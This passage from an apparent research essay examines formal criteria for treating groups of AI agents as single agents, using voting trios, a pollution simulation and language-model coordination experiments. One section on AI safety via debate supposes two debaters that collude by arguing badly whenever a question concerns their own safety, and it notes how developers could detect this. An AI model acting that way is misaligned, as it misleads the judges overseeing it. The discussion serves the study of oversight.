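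This is not evidence that a model really rewrites itself as it reads. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never calculates the changed weights, and their result holds even for an untrained network with random weights. The required change also depends on the word the block is processing, so in general there is no single new set of weights that could be called the agent's new policy. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other positions in the text but leaves models trained on language to later work.

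Whether a program counts as an agent can depend on whether the causal model includes its history as an input. Kenton and colleagues show this with a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, staying with a machine that has just paid out and otherwise switching. If the model includes the last result as an input, the program's policy is one fixed rule, whichever machine pays. If the model leaves out the last result and merges successive rounds, the policy appears to respond to which machine pays, and their algorithm classifies the program's choice as an agent's decision.

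Both models are correct, and the same choice arises for every program that learns. Reinforcement learning is a fixed procedure applied to a growing record of actions and rewards. If the whole record counts as an input, even the training process, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a clear case of an agent, follows a fixed rule. Abel and colleagues cite Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so one should ask what it is adaptive to.

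The most useful inputs for an overseer of AI agents to include are probably those the overseer will know when making a prediction. An overseer who knows the task and the agents' permissions, but not the thousands of messages they have exchanged, will see them respond differently to the same known facts. For this overseer, the agents adapt and the second assumption of Proposition 16 fails. An overseer who could take every message into account would see the agents follow a fixed rule.

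Many systems built around frozen models also change in other ways. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) describes an outer program that learns which of 729 configurations of prompts, tools, memory and planning to give a frozen model. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026), a small policy learns from a user's feedback and steers an agent whose parameters stay the same. A certificate that the weights are unchanged would therefore not show that the whole system's behaviour is fixed.

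### Could the result support a safety assurance?

Proposition 16 could give a useful assurance about simple groups. Suppose a bank runs ten short programs that sort customer complaints, none of which has a memory or learns. The bank can record every input and check that the programs' rules do not change. It then knows that the group will treat the same complaints in the same way whatever else happens, so its pre-deployment test results will still hold.

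In principle the same is true of a group of frozen language models, if the outer programs are frozen too and the one-agent model includes the full history. But the bank could not test such a group in the same way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten pieces. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts policies that people fix at design time and can inspect in advance with agents that work out a course of action while they run. A frozen language model is a fixed function, as the paper acknowledges, but nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in each situation.

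Proposition 16 also applies only when the rules stay exactly the same, and real rules rarely do. Suppose a software update gives each of 100 agents a 1 percent chance, independently of the others, of taking some action it never took before. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, so a change that is hard to detect in any one member can be large for the group.

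Even when the assumptions hold, a group that is not a non-trivial agent may still pursue a goal in the ordinary sense. A chess program with fixed code always treats the same position the same way, whoever its opponent is. If the one-agent model includes the position as an input, then by Proposition 16 the program is not a non-trivial agent. We can still predict its moves by taking Dennett's intentional stance, because the program responds to its opponent through the position on the board. Similarly, a group of frozen language models that reads about each obstacle and finds a way around it could be dangerous without being a non-trivial agent.

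Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind might provide assurance about AI safety via debate. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a judge can find the truth. This works only if the models really oppose each other. They call Proposition 16 "a simple example" of the conditions they have in mind, and don't claim that it already covers debates between language models.

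I think it would miss the most worrying form of collusion. Suppose training has left both debaters with a habit of arguing badly whenever a question concerns their own safety. Their rules are fixed, and a model that includes the whole transcript loses no information, so the proposition applies. It correctly implies that the pair will treat the same transcript the same way in every situation, but the pair will still mislead the judge whenever such a question comes up. To find this habit, the developers would have to vary the questions and see whether the arguments get worse on those about the debaters' safety. If the developers retrain the debaters after each round, the rules are no longer fixed, and the proposition does not apply to the training process as a whole.

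## Other formal criteria for collective agents

Suppose three AI agents review every update to a company's software. Each votes to release the update or hold it back, the majority decides, and a script carries out the decision. Under the causal criterion, the trio counts as one agent if each member votes for the result it prefers. The trio then makes the same choices as a single agent that wants whatever at least two members want, and those choices change whenever new payoffs change what the majority prefers. As in the file-format game, it is not enough for each vote to be a best response. If all three want to release the update but all vote to hold it, each vote is still a best response, because no member can change the result by switching alone.

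Other definitions are based on whether the members gain from acting together, what the group can do, or how its members influence each other over time. The same trio can count as one agent under some of these definitions but not others.

### Groups in which every member gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A high probability means that the agent both expects and favours the outcome. They justify this by noting that developers train language models to maximise the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. They therefore define the utility of outcome o for agent i as log Pᵢ(o).

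The group's distribution is the logarithmic pool of its members' distributions:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities also add up to 1. With equal weights, the pool is a rescaled geometric mean, so an outcome that one member considers almost impossible gets a low probability even if the others consider it likely. A group is "unanimously compositional" if no member has a lower expected utility under the pool than under its own distribution. The strict version requires every member to have a higher expected utility under the pool.

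When there are only two outcomes, the members cannot all gain. If a reviewer releases updates with probability 0.8, release is its more likely outcome and therefore its better one, so it gains only if the group releases with a probability above 0.8. Similarly, a reviewer that leans towards holding gains only if the group holds more often than it would alone. The group would therefore have to be more extreme than every member in the direction that member leans, which is impossible because the pool always lies between the lowest and highest of its members' probabilities. Lee and colleagues state their theorem for two agents, and this argument extends it to any number.

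With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose the reviewers are choosing how to deal with a fault. They all favour a patch, but each has a different second choice.

| | Patch | Rewrite | Roll back | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second reviewer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Third reviewer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Pool with equal weights | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

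The geometric mean is 0.90 for the patch and 0.02 for each of the other options (the cube root of 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.01). Dividing these by their sum, 0.96, gives the last row. Every reviewer's expected utility rises from −0.39 to −0.34 (using natural logarithms), because each gives up most of the probability of its second choice in exchange for a more likely patch.

The size of member i's gain is

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

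where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A member can therefore gain only if the group's distribution is less spread out than its own. This also explains why the members can't all gain if the group simply averages their probabilities. An average of several distributions is at least as spread out as they are on average, so it cannot be less spread out than every one of them. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to picking a member at random and letting it decide.

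Majority voting is neither kind of pooling, so the result about two outcomes does not apply to it. If each reviewer independently votes to release with probability 0.8, the majority releases with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. This is more extreme than any member's probability, so all three gain. If the third reviewer instead votes to release with probability 0.3, the majority releases with probability 0.736 and all three lose. The verdict on this criterion therefore depends on whether the members agree, even when the voting rule stays the same.

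An agent with utility log Pᵢ would do best by always choosing its most likely outcome, so a reviewer that releases only 80 percent of updates isn't maximising its own utility. Much of what it gains from the group comes from acting more decisively, which it could have done alone. The gain is also measured against the agent getting its own distribution of outcomes, which may be impossible outside the group.

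This definition excludes groups almost entirely through its requirement that everyone gains, because pooling alone excludes nothing. Lee and colleagues prove that one can write any distribution as a pool of any number of different members. They also prove that for some sets of agents no choice of positive weights benefits everyone, and that a member's gain need not extend to its own parts. A company might gain from joining a consortium while its research department loses. They developed the theory mainly for competing tendencies inside a single neural network, and caution that the members in such a decomposition need not correspond to any identifiable part of the network.

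### What a group is able to choose

One can also describe a group by the choices that its members have together. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, divide the world into an agent and its environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts that the agent can choose, a set of states that the environment can be in, and a function that gives the result of each act in each state. The frame for one reviewer looks like this:

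| | Others both vote to release | Others split | Others both vote to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Votes to release** | release | release | hold |
| **Votes to hold** | release | hold | hold |

The other reviewers' votes are part of this reviewer's environment, and neither of the reviewer's acts guarantees a result. The trio can guarantee either result, because four of its eight combinations of votes lead to release and the other four to holding. Since the framework lets us merge acts that have the same results, the trio effectively has two acts, "release" and "hold".

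Garrabrant and colleagues call the reviewer a multiplicative subagent of the trio. In general, a member chooses x, its teammates choose y, z is the state of the team's environment, and a function f(x, y, z) gives the result. The member's environment includes both y and z, whereas the team chooses both x and y and has only z as its environment. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. For example, a person who has promised not to take the coast road is an additive subagent of her earlier self.

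Their decomposition theorem shows that every case of subagency combines these two relations, so we can always get from the larger agent to the smaller by first restricting the options and then picking out a member. Suppose the company could release an update, hold it or withdraw the whole product. If we remove the option to withdraw, we get the trio, and if we then move two of the votes into the environment, we get a single reviewer.

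The framework is therefore good at describing options that a group has and none of its members has, which the theorems about combining judgments don't allow. But it does not pick out the groups that really act as one, because we can combine the choices of any set of agents on paper, including those of two rival ferry companies. The two agents choosing a file format can jointly choose the new one, but we can't determine from the frame whether they will. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a full treatment of utilities to later work, and without these we cannot express the claim that a group maximises anything.

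Garrabrant has since worked on a framework closer to causal abstraction. *Factored space models*, by Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, deals with causes at several levels of description, where the large-scale variables are functions of the small-scale ones. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest translating their theory into this framework, partly because it more naturally handles mechanisms that are not independent of each other.

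### Simplifying a causal model or a game

Jørgensen and colleagues simplify causal models. Researchers who study groups of software agents often start instead from a game in which all the players move at once and their moves together determine the next position. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) shows how to build such a game from a causal model. Each step in the game corresponds to an intervention on the variables the agents control. For the trio, setting the three votes takes the game from "undecided" to "released" or "held".

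In a second paper, *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026) prove that the order of simplifying and building the game doesn't matter. An analyst can build the game for the three reviewers and then simplify it, or she can first replace the three votes with one decision in the causal model and then build a game from that. Both methods produce the same simple game, so the choice of order can't by itself make two analysts disagree.

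They also show that a causal dependency in the simple model implies one in the detailed model. If the trio's decision depends on a test report, then something in the detailed model of the votes depends on that report too. The reverse does not hold in general. If two reviewers always vote to release, the third may follow the test report closely without ever affecting the decision. An investigator who finds a dependency in a correct simple model can therefore infer one among the members, but if she finds none, she can't conclude that no member responded to the report.

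These results justify moving between levels, but they don't settle when a group is an agent. The 2025 paper also uses Joseph Halpern's definition of the actual cause of a particular event to help identify what each member contributed. Roughly, a set of facts caused an event if changing them, while holding some other facts fixed, would have prevented it, and changing only part of the set would not. If the trio votes two to one for release, each vote for release is a cause on its own. If it votes three to zero, no single vote is a cause, but any two votes together are.

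### Groups whose members constrain each other

Other criteria depend on a group's internal organisation. Integrated information theory began as a theory of consciousness, but Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, use it to find the boundary between an agent and its environment. Its main quantity, Φ, measures how much a system constrains its own past and future states as a whole, beyond what its separate parts do. The calculation has three steps:

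1. The researcher sets the system to each of its possible states and records the probabilities of the states that follow.
2. For the current state, she works out what each element, and each combination of elements, implies about the system's previous and next states. A combination counts only if it implies more than its parts do separately.
3. She considers every way of dividing the system and cutting the influence of one part on the rest. Φ is the change made by the least damaging cut.

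A set of elements forms an entity with its own causal border if adding or removing any element would lower Φ.

Φ is zero whenever influence between two parts of a system runs in only one direction. The trio that votes once fails because the votes affect the script but nothing affects the reviewers in return. Suppose instead that the reviewers vote every hour, and each adopts the previous round's majority view. If the first reviewer has just voted to release and the other two votes are equally likely to go either way, the second will vote to release next time with probability 3/4. If the first and third have both voted to release, the second will certainly do so next time. The two votes together thus determine the second reviewer's next vote, which neither does alone. Φ can now be above zero for the three reviewers. The script is still not part of the entity, because it influences none of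 them.

Albantakis and colleagues tried the theory on a simulated agent that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others, with 97.7 percent accuracy. Its controller has 72 logic gates, which they grouped into seven units: two sensors, three internal units and two motors. The three internal units, which contain 43 gates, formed a maximum of Φ, so the sensors and motors count as environment. Φ was only 0.032 when they described the internal units gate by gate, and higher when they described them as three units. The same cut affects only two gates in the first description but disturbs the constraints among all three units in the second. They conclude that the system of units is more autonomous than the set of gates that composes it.

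They also argue that the coarser description explains things that the detailed one does not. To move left, the agent switches one motor on and keeps the other off. At the level of gates, each motor's state has its own immediate cause and nothing accounts for the two states occurring together, but at the level of units, one combination of a sensor and two internal units accounts for this. Albantakis and colleagues accept that an observer could predict the movement from the gates alone. On the behavioural view, an agent description only needs to predict successfully under intervention, whereas they mainly ask what caused what.

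Φ is hard to calculate even for small systems. The standard software could not analyze 43 gates exhaustively, so Albantakis and colleagues relied on the simple wiring of their example. They could not rule out that a smaller set of gates, or a different grouping, would have a higher Φ. Step 1 alone would be impossible for a group of language models, which can be in far too many states. A group's score could also depend on the version of the theory. Albantakis and colleagues use version 3.0, while *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) cites a version 4.0.

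### Groups that carry information into their own future

In 2014, David Krakauer and colleagues proposed an information theory of individuality meant to cover everything from cells to cultures. On their account, an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and it doesn't need a physical boundary such as a cell wall. The simplest measure of this is the mutual information between the group's present state and its next one, which is how much learning the present state reduces uncertainty about the next, in bits. Researchers have since applied related measures to groups of language-model agents.

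If the trio judges each update on its merits, and good and bad updates arrive at random, its last decision provides no information about its next one, so the measure is zero. If it instead follows precedent, repeating its last decision nine times in ten, and releases updates as often as it holds them, the measure is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

Some of this continuity may come from the environment. If good updates arrive in long runs, a trio that only follows the quality of the updates will also tend to repeat itself. To account for this, one can measure how much the group's present state helps predict its next state once the state of the environment is known. This measure is zero for the trio, but would be above zero for a group that follows precedent. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish organismal, colonial and driven individuals by how much they depend on their environment and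 how much they inherit from their own past.

None of this requires a goal. A trio that alternated between releasing and holding updates, regardless of what they were like, would score the full 1 bit.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table compares the trio that votes once on each update with the trio that copies the previous round's majority every hour.

| Criterion | Votes once, each member for what it prefers | Copies the last majority every hour |
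|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction with a non-trivial agent | One agent | Not one agent, because no change in payoffs affects it |
| Every member gains from the majority's decision | Yes if the members are alike, no if one is opposed | The same |
| Cartesian frames | A team, like any set of agents | The same |
| Integrated information | Not an entity, since Φ = 0 | Possibly an entity |
| Information carried forward | None if updates arrive at random | The full 1 bit if release and hold are equally likely at first |

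The two criteria based on internal organisation count the copying reviewers as one agent because the reviewers strongly influence each other, but causal abstraction does not, because the group pursues no goal. The results are reversed for the group that holds a single vote, because the vote has no lasting effect on the members but follows what most of them want. List and Pettit would probably reject both groups, since neither has much that functions as a belief.

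Someone who wants to predict which updates the company will release has good reason to prefer the behavioural test. Suppose the company deletes the copying reviewers after every round and starts three new ones that read the last result. No reviewer can now influence an earlier one, so Φ is zero for the whole series, although the votes are the same as before. Many language-model agents work in roughly this way, starting afresh with notes from a previous session. It would be odd if restarting them meant that the group was no longer an entity, even though it behaved as before.

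The wiring does matter to someone who plans to interfere with it. If an engineer deletes one of the permanent reviewers, two remain, but if she deletes a temporary one, three new reviewers arrive an hour later. A causal test can detect this difference if the modeller includes such deletions among the interventions. It is still disputed whether organisation matters when it makes no difference to any intervention that anyone cares about. It might matter for consciousness, the original subject of integrated information theory, but it would not help an operator control a group of AI agents.

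Benefit to members is also a poor test of whether they act as one agent. An eighteenth-century navy forced men into service, and its ships manoeuvred as single units although many of the sailors would have been better off at home. Benefit may help predict whether a group will last when its members are free to leave. AI agents usually stay where their operator puts them, so this applies to them only if they can refuse work or look for other partners.

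The trio's goal may also come from outside the trio. Burgess (2018), in *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)*, distinguishes agency that lies within a unit from agency that a unit has through its connection to an outside source, which he calls subordination. If all three reviewers vote as the company's owner would want, one can predict the trio's votes well by treating it as an agent with the owner's goals. To find out whether the trio holds those goals independently, an experimenter would have to change what the owner wants, let the reviewers know, and see whether their votes change too.

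## A simulated test: countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues tested their criterion on a simulated world of five countries, whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. They changed what the citizens wanted and checked whether each country responded as a single agent would. They present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

Each citizen has the utility

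aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The number a is what the citizen gains from the first units of pollution at home (through cheap energy, say), b is how quickly further units turn from a gain into a nuisance, and d is how much the citizen minds pollution in the world as a whole. These numbers vary at random from citizen to citizen. An intervention lowers a citizen's a, as a tax or a campaign might. The values of a lie between 0.35 and 0.65, and an intervention can take off at most 0.1.

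The simulation compares three voting rules:

- Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG): the citizens report their utility functions, the country chooses the level that gives them the highest total utility, and a system of payments makes it in their interest to report honestly.
- Median: every citizen votes for a level, and the middle vote wins.
- Random dictator: the country picks one citizen by lot, who decides alone.

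In the standard version of VCG, each citizen pays for the loss their report causes to everyone else. Suppose a factory would be worth 3 to Ann and would cost her neighbours 4 in total. If she reports honestly, the factory does not open. If she claims it is worth 5 to her, it opens, but she pays 4 for something worth 3 to her.

### Each country as one player

The simpler model has five players in place of 1,000. Each country has a utility of the same form as a citizen's,

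Aq − Bq² − DQ²,

and chooses its own q while the others choose theirs. One more unit of pollution at home also adds one unit to the world total, so the country's utility changes at the rate A − 2Bq − 2DQ. At the country's best level this rate is zero, which gives

q = ½(A/B) − (D/B)Q.

A country therefore pollutes less when the world total is higher, and D/B measures how strongly it responds. Adding up this equation over all the countries and solving for Q gives the total in the Nash equilibrium:

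Q = ½ × (sum of A/B) / (1 + sum of D/B).

Take two countries with A/B equal to 0.4 and 0.2, and D/B equal to 0.1 for both. Total pollution is ½ × 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.25. The first country pollutes 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.175 and the second 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.075. If a tax lowers the first country's A/B to 0.28, its pollution falls to 0.12 and the total to 0.20. The second country responds to its neighbour's cut by polluting slightly more, 0.08, although nobody's preferences there have changed.

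Under the VCG rule, this model is exactly right. The country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and q and Q are the same for all of them, so the sum is

(sum of a) × q − (sum of b) × q² − (sum of d) × Q².

This is the country's utility with A, B and D equal to the three sums. A tax lowers A by the total of its reductions to the citizens' a and does not change B or D. The equilibrium is unique, so this case avoids the problem that disqualified the two agents choosing a file format.

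The same algebra works for a country in which one particular citizen always decides, since A, B and D are then that citizen's own a, b and d. Such a country would pass the test even though its other citizens have no influence. It differs from a country using VCG in the intervention mapping ω, which translates changes in the citizens into changes in the country. Under VCG, taxing any citizen changes the country's goal, while under a permanent dictator only taxing the dictator does.

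### Learning the translation

For the other two rules, ω can't be written down directly, so Jørgensen and colleagues estimate it from the simulation. They also estimate it for VCG, where they can check the estimates against the true values. A single observation gives one equation for each country but leaves two unknowns, A/B and D/B. They assume that interventions change only A/B, which is true for VCG but might not be for the median rule.

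For VCG and the median rule, Jørgensen and colleagues first estimate D/B by taxing only the other countries. In the two-country example, the tax on the first country moved the world total from 0.25 to 0.20 and the second country's pollution from 0.075 to 0.080. The slope is 0.005 / −0.05 = −0.1, so D/B is 0.1. The simulation uses ten such interventions per country and fits a straight line through the results. For the random dictator, they skip this step and set D/B to the average of the citizens' d/b, because a country that draws a dictator keen on pollution raises both its own level and the world total, which would bias the slope.

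A neural network then learns to map the interventions on all 1,000 citizens to one value of A/B for each country. The equilibrium formula uses these values to calculate five pollution levels. Training reduces the squared difference between these levels and the ones that the citizens' votes produce. Jørgensen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others from the same distribution.

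The table gives the average absolute error on the test interventions, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention or, for the random dictator, the average of those levels over many draws.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the model with countries as agents | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
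| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The average values of a, b and d imply a total pollution of about 8.3 under VCG before any intervention, so an error of 0.062 is less than 1 percent. A VCG country is exactly one agent and the estimates of D/B were exact, so this error comes entirely from the network's imperfect learning. A perfect agent therefore scores 95 percent on this test. Some of the median rule's error presumably has the same source, so its 88.6 percent does not measure how close those countries are to being agents.

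Countries that use the median rule depart slightly from the model because the citizen in the middle can change. Suppose a country has three citizens. The first always wants a pollution level of 0.20, the second wants 0.40 − 0.5Q, where Q is the world total, and the third always wants 0.05. When Q is 0.3, the second citizen wants 0.25, so the middle vote is the first citizen's 0.20. When Q is 0.6, the second citizen wants 0.10 and becomes the middle voter. The country's pollution level doesn't respond to the world total until the total passes 0.4, and then it responds strongly, which no single value of D/B can describe.

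In a country with hundreds of similar citizens, different people may cast the median vote at different times, but they want nearly the same thing, so a single value should be a close approximation. The results for individual countries are consistent with this. In the largest, with 412 citizens, the model's error under the median rule is 7 percent of the baseline's, and in the two smallest, with 107 and 99, it is 22 and 16 percent. Under VCG, the model does no worse on the small countries than on the large one. But this is one simulated world with five countries, and a median may also be harder for a network to learn than a sum.

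### Why the random dictator fails

Once a country under the random dictator rule has drawn its dictator, it is exactly one agent, with the dictator's utility. Someone who knew all five countries' dictators could calculate the pollution levels exactly from the equilibrium formula. The network doesn't receive this information, and it has to give one answer for each intervention.

In the two-country example, suppose half of the first country's citizens have an A/B of 0.6 and the other half 0.2. The country pollutes about 0.267 if the lot picks a ruler from the first half, and about 0.083 if it picks one from the second. The average is still 0.175, but a prediction of 0.175 is wrong by 0.092 every time, even though the country always does exactly what its ruler wants.

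In the simulation, the draw matters far more than the interventions do. The ratio a/b can be almost three and a half times as high for one citizen as for another in the same country, while a tax typically lowers it by no more than a fifth. As a result, even the baseline's error is nearly four times as large as it is under the other rules.

The most likely reason the model did worse than the baseline is overfitting. The network has about 260,000 adjustable weights and only 1,000 training examples, so it can fit chance features of particular draws as if they were effects of the interventions. The draw alone does not explain the worse result, since the network could have matched the baseline by outputting the same five values of A/B every time. More training data would probably bring its error down to the baseline's or slightly below, but not much further.

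So the −9.3 percent is poor evidence that these countries lack goals. A better argument for that conclusion needs no simulation. A utility of the form Aq − Bq² − DQ² (with B and D positive) has a single best level of pollution in any situation. A country that pollutes 0.267 one year and 0.083 the next, with the same citizens and the same circumstances abroad, can't be maximising one such utility in both years. It is a series of agents, each with its own goal. Whether to call the country one agent depends on whether the model includes the name of the dictator. A foreign minister who reads the news can predict this year's policy very well by treating the country as an agent, but not next year's.

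Measuring the error differently would also change the result. The criterion compares probability distributions, whereas this test compares single numbers. If the simpler model drew each country's A, B and D at random from its citizens' values, it would give the right distribution of pollution levels, and a score based on distributions would be nearly perfect.

### Does a good score show agency?

The two successes are also less informative than they look. For any fixed values of D/B, the model can reproduce any pollution levels at all, by setting each country's

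A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q).

Suppose the first country pollutes 0.05 and the second 0.30, for reasons unrelated to what anyone wants. The total is 0.35, so these levels are the Nash equilibrium if A/B is 0.17 for the first country and 0.67 for the second. These A/B values just restate the pollution levels, so a network that has learned to predict one has learned to predict the other.

The objection that an unrestricted ω can account for any behaviour applies here. A computer in one country might ignore the citizens and set pollution at twenty times the average tax in the country next door. Because the network receives every country's taxes, it could learn this rule and give the country whatever A/B produces the right answer. The country would score as well as the others, although its supposed goal would change whenever its neighbour's taxes did.

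A low error therefore shows that the citizens' preferences predict the pollution levels. It can't confirm the assumption that D/B stays fixed under the median rule, because the network can make up for a wrong D/B by adjusting A/B. For VCG, the algebra shows, without any simulation, that the countries are agents.

The baseline is also weak, since it amounts to predicting that taxes have no effect. A fairer comparison would be with the same network trained to predict pollution directly. Under VCG, pollution is a linear function of the five countries' average taxes, so an ordinary regression on those five numbers would have zero error, compared with 0.062 for the agent model, without assuming that anyone has a goal.

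### Surrogate models

Jørgensen and colleagues built the simulation as an example of surrogate modelling, in which a simple model stands in for one that is too slow or too opaque to experiment with. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply causal abstraction to this task, in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*. Their detailed model is an epidemic on a grid, where each person can catch the disease from immediate neighbours, recover, and later become susceptible again. The surrogate tracks only the number of people in each state. As in the pollution study, a neural network learns ω. The surrogates ran about three times as fast as the original in these experiments.

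Dyer and colleagues compared three kinds of surrogate: the standard equations for disease spread, a neural network with no built-in information about disease, and a hybrid that passed the output of the equations through a network. They trained each kind twice, once on simulations that included lockdowns and once on simulations without them. The table shows the average squared errors, all on the same scale, when the test included lockdowns.

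| Surrogate | Trained with lockdowns | Trained without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 8.15 | 22.4 |
| Network only | 3.48 | 49.4 |
| Hybrid | 3.35 | 18.5 |

After training with lockdowns, the network alone did almost as well as the hybrid, so comparing them on familiar interventions would give little evidence that the equations describe anything real. When lockdowns were absent from the training data, the network's error was more than two and a half times the hybrid's. Knowledge of how diseases spread was useful mainly for predicting the effects of interventions the surrogate had not been trained on.

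The hybrid was still unreliable, however. In one example, the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, but in the detailed model the lockdown reduced them. The untutored network did even worse. In one of five training runs, it ranked no lockdown as the best policy, although that was the worst policy in the detailed model.

The pollution study corresponds to the first column of this table, because the test interventions were of the same kind as the training interventions. It also lacks a counterpart to the network-only surrogate. Adding one and testing both models on kinds of intervention that were not used in training would show whether treating countries as agents helps.

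### Tests that a goal could fail

A first improvement would be to make each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. The formal definition would already require this if each country's utility were a separate variable, but the simulation combines all five utilities into one variable. With this restriction, a tax in the first country can't change what the second country wants. The model then has to predict the second country's response from that country's D/B alone, so the country whose computer copies its neighbour's taxes would almost certainly fail the test.

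The method for estimating D/B already includes a small test of this kind. Two interventions determine a straight line, and the other eight show whether the country stays on it. In the two-country example, if a heavier tax abroad lowers the world total to 0.15, the second country must pollute 0.085 to stay on its line. For countries that use the median rule, the distance of the points from the line would be better evidence of agency than the 88.6 percent.

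A harder test would change something other than a. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that agent-based surrogates could answer questions such as how one country would react if another adopted a certain policy. Suppose a treaty holds the first country to a pollution level of 0.10. The agent model predicts that the second will choose q so that q = 0.1 − 0.1 × (0.10 + q), which gives about 0.082. A network that turns citizens' preferences into pollution levels has no input for a treaty, so it makes no prediction. If real responses to treaties matched the agent model's predictions without further training, that would be good evidence that the countries pursue the goals the model assigns to them. Median-voting countries might well roughly match these predictions, because the middle vote changes little in a large population.

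All three voting rules also spare the model one of the main difficulties with group agents, which is that members vote strategically. VCG makes honesty pay, a dictator has no reason to misstate her own wishes, and under the median rule a citizen who wants more than the middle vote can't raise it by asking for even more. (With only one number to decide, the discursive dilemma can't arise either.)

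If the country instead set pollution at the average of the votes, citizens could gain by exaggerating. Suppose three citizens want levels of 1, 2 and 6. If they all vote honestly, the country pollutes 3, but the third citizen can raise this to 6 by voting for 15. If the ballot allows votes from 0 to 10, the first two citizens will vote for 0 and the third for 10, and the country will pollute about 3.3. If it allows votes up to 15, the country will pollute 5. An outsider who treated the country as one agent would conclude that it had come to want more pollution, even though only the range of allowed votes had changed.

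## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In the pollution study, the researchers wrote the citizens' utility functions themselves, so they could work out what each country would do if it were a single agent. Nobody writes down a utility function for a language model, so an experimenter would have to infer a group's goal from its behavior. Jørgensen and colleagues propose doing this with their criterion and existing goal-directedness scores for single models. No published experiment seems to have done this yet. The closest studies measure how well groups of language models coordinate and solve problems, and how strongly the members influence each other. A group can score high on any of these measures without having a goal of its own.

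### Information that only the group carries

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents a guessing game. Each agent guesses a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

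Suppose three agents must make guesses that add up to 30, and each guesses 8. The total is 24, so each adds 4 and the total becomes 36. If each then subtracts 4, they are back at 24, and they can repeat this forever. They would succeed if one agent added 6 and the other two kept their guesses, but they have no way to agree on which one should add 6. In 7,150 preliminary runs, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent.

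Riedl then ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave every agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction for each agent to think about what the others might do and how its own guess would affect the result.

To find out whether a group is more than ten separate guessers, Riedl compares how well the whole group and its individual members predict the group's next state. One of the scores is

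I(V now; V next) − the sum over all members of I(member's guess now; V next),

where I is mutual information in bits and V describes the group as a whole. In the guessing game, V is the distance between the total and the target.

A simple card game shows how the score works. In each round, two agents each show a red or a green card, and V is whether the cards match. The cards are equally likely to match or differ in the first round, and they keep matching or differing in every later round, but the colours are otherwise random. Knowing whether the cards match in one round therefore gives 1 bit of information about whether they will match in the next, while seeing only one card gives none. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Information that the parts provide only jointly is called synergy.

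Suppose both agents always show the same colour and never change it, and V is that colour. V again predicts its next value perfectly, but so does either card alone, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative score can therefore result from duplication and does not prove that a group lacks synergy, so Riedl also measures synergy in pairs of agents.

This score, like the measure of information carried forward, does not require a system to have a goal. Riedl notes that synergy can arise in systems as simple as the spread of a contagion.

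The typical score was above zero under all three prompts, after corrections for small samples and trends over time. The evidence was weakest for the prompt about other agents (p = 0.02, compared with less than one in a million for the other two). The evidence also depends heavily on pooling the groups. When they were tested separately, only about 3.5 percent had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5 percent that a well-calibrated test would give by chance.

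The third prompt had a clearer effect on a different measure, how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. This was near zero under the first two prompts and well above zero under the third. The agents also developed more distinct habits, with some consistently guessing higher than others. But the third agent's guess added almost nothing to what the most informative pair already predicted. Riedl attributes this to the agents all adjusting to the same feedback, since they could not respond to any particular partner.

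Riedl describes the groups given the third prompt as integrated, goal-directed units. Yet groups succeeded about equally often under all three prompts, so a prediction that a group would reach its target would have been about as accurate whether or not its members thought about each other. Groups did better when they had both synergy and overlap between members' information, but neither alone predicted success. The third prompt may have improved performance slightly by increasing synergy, but the estimated effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

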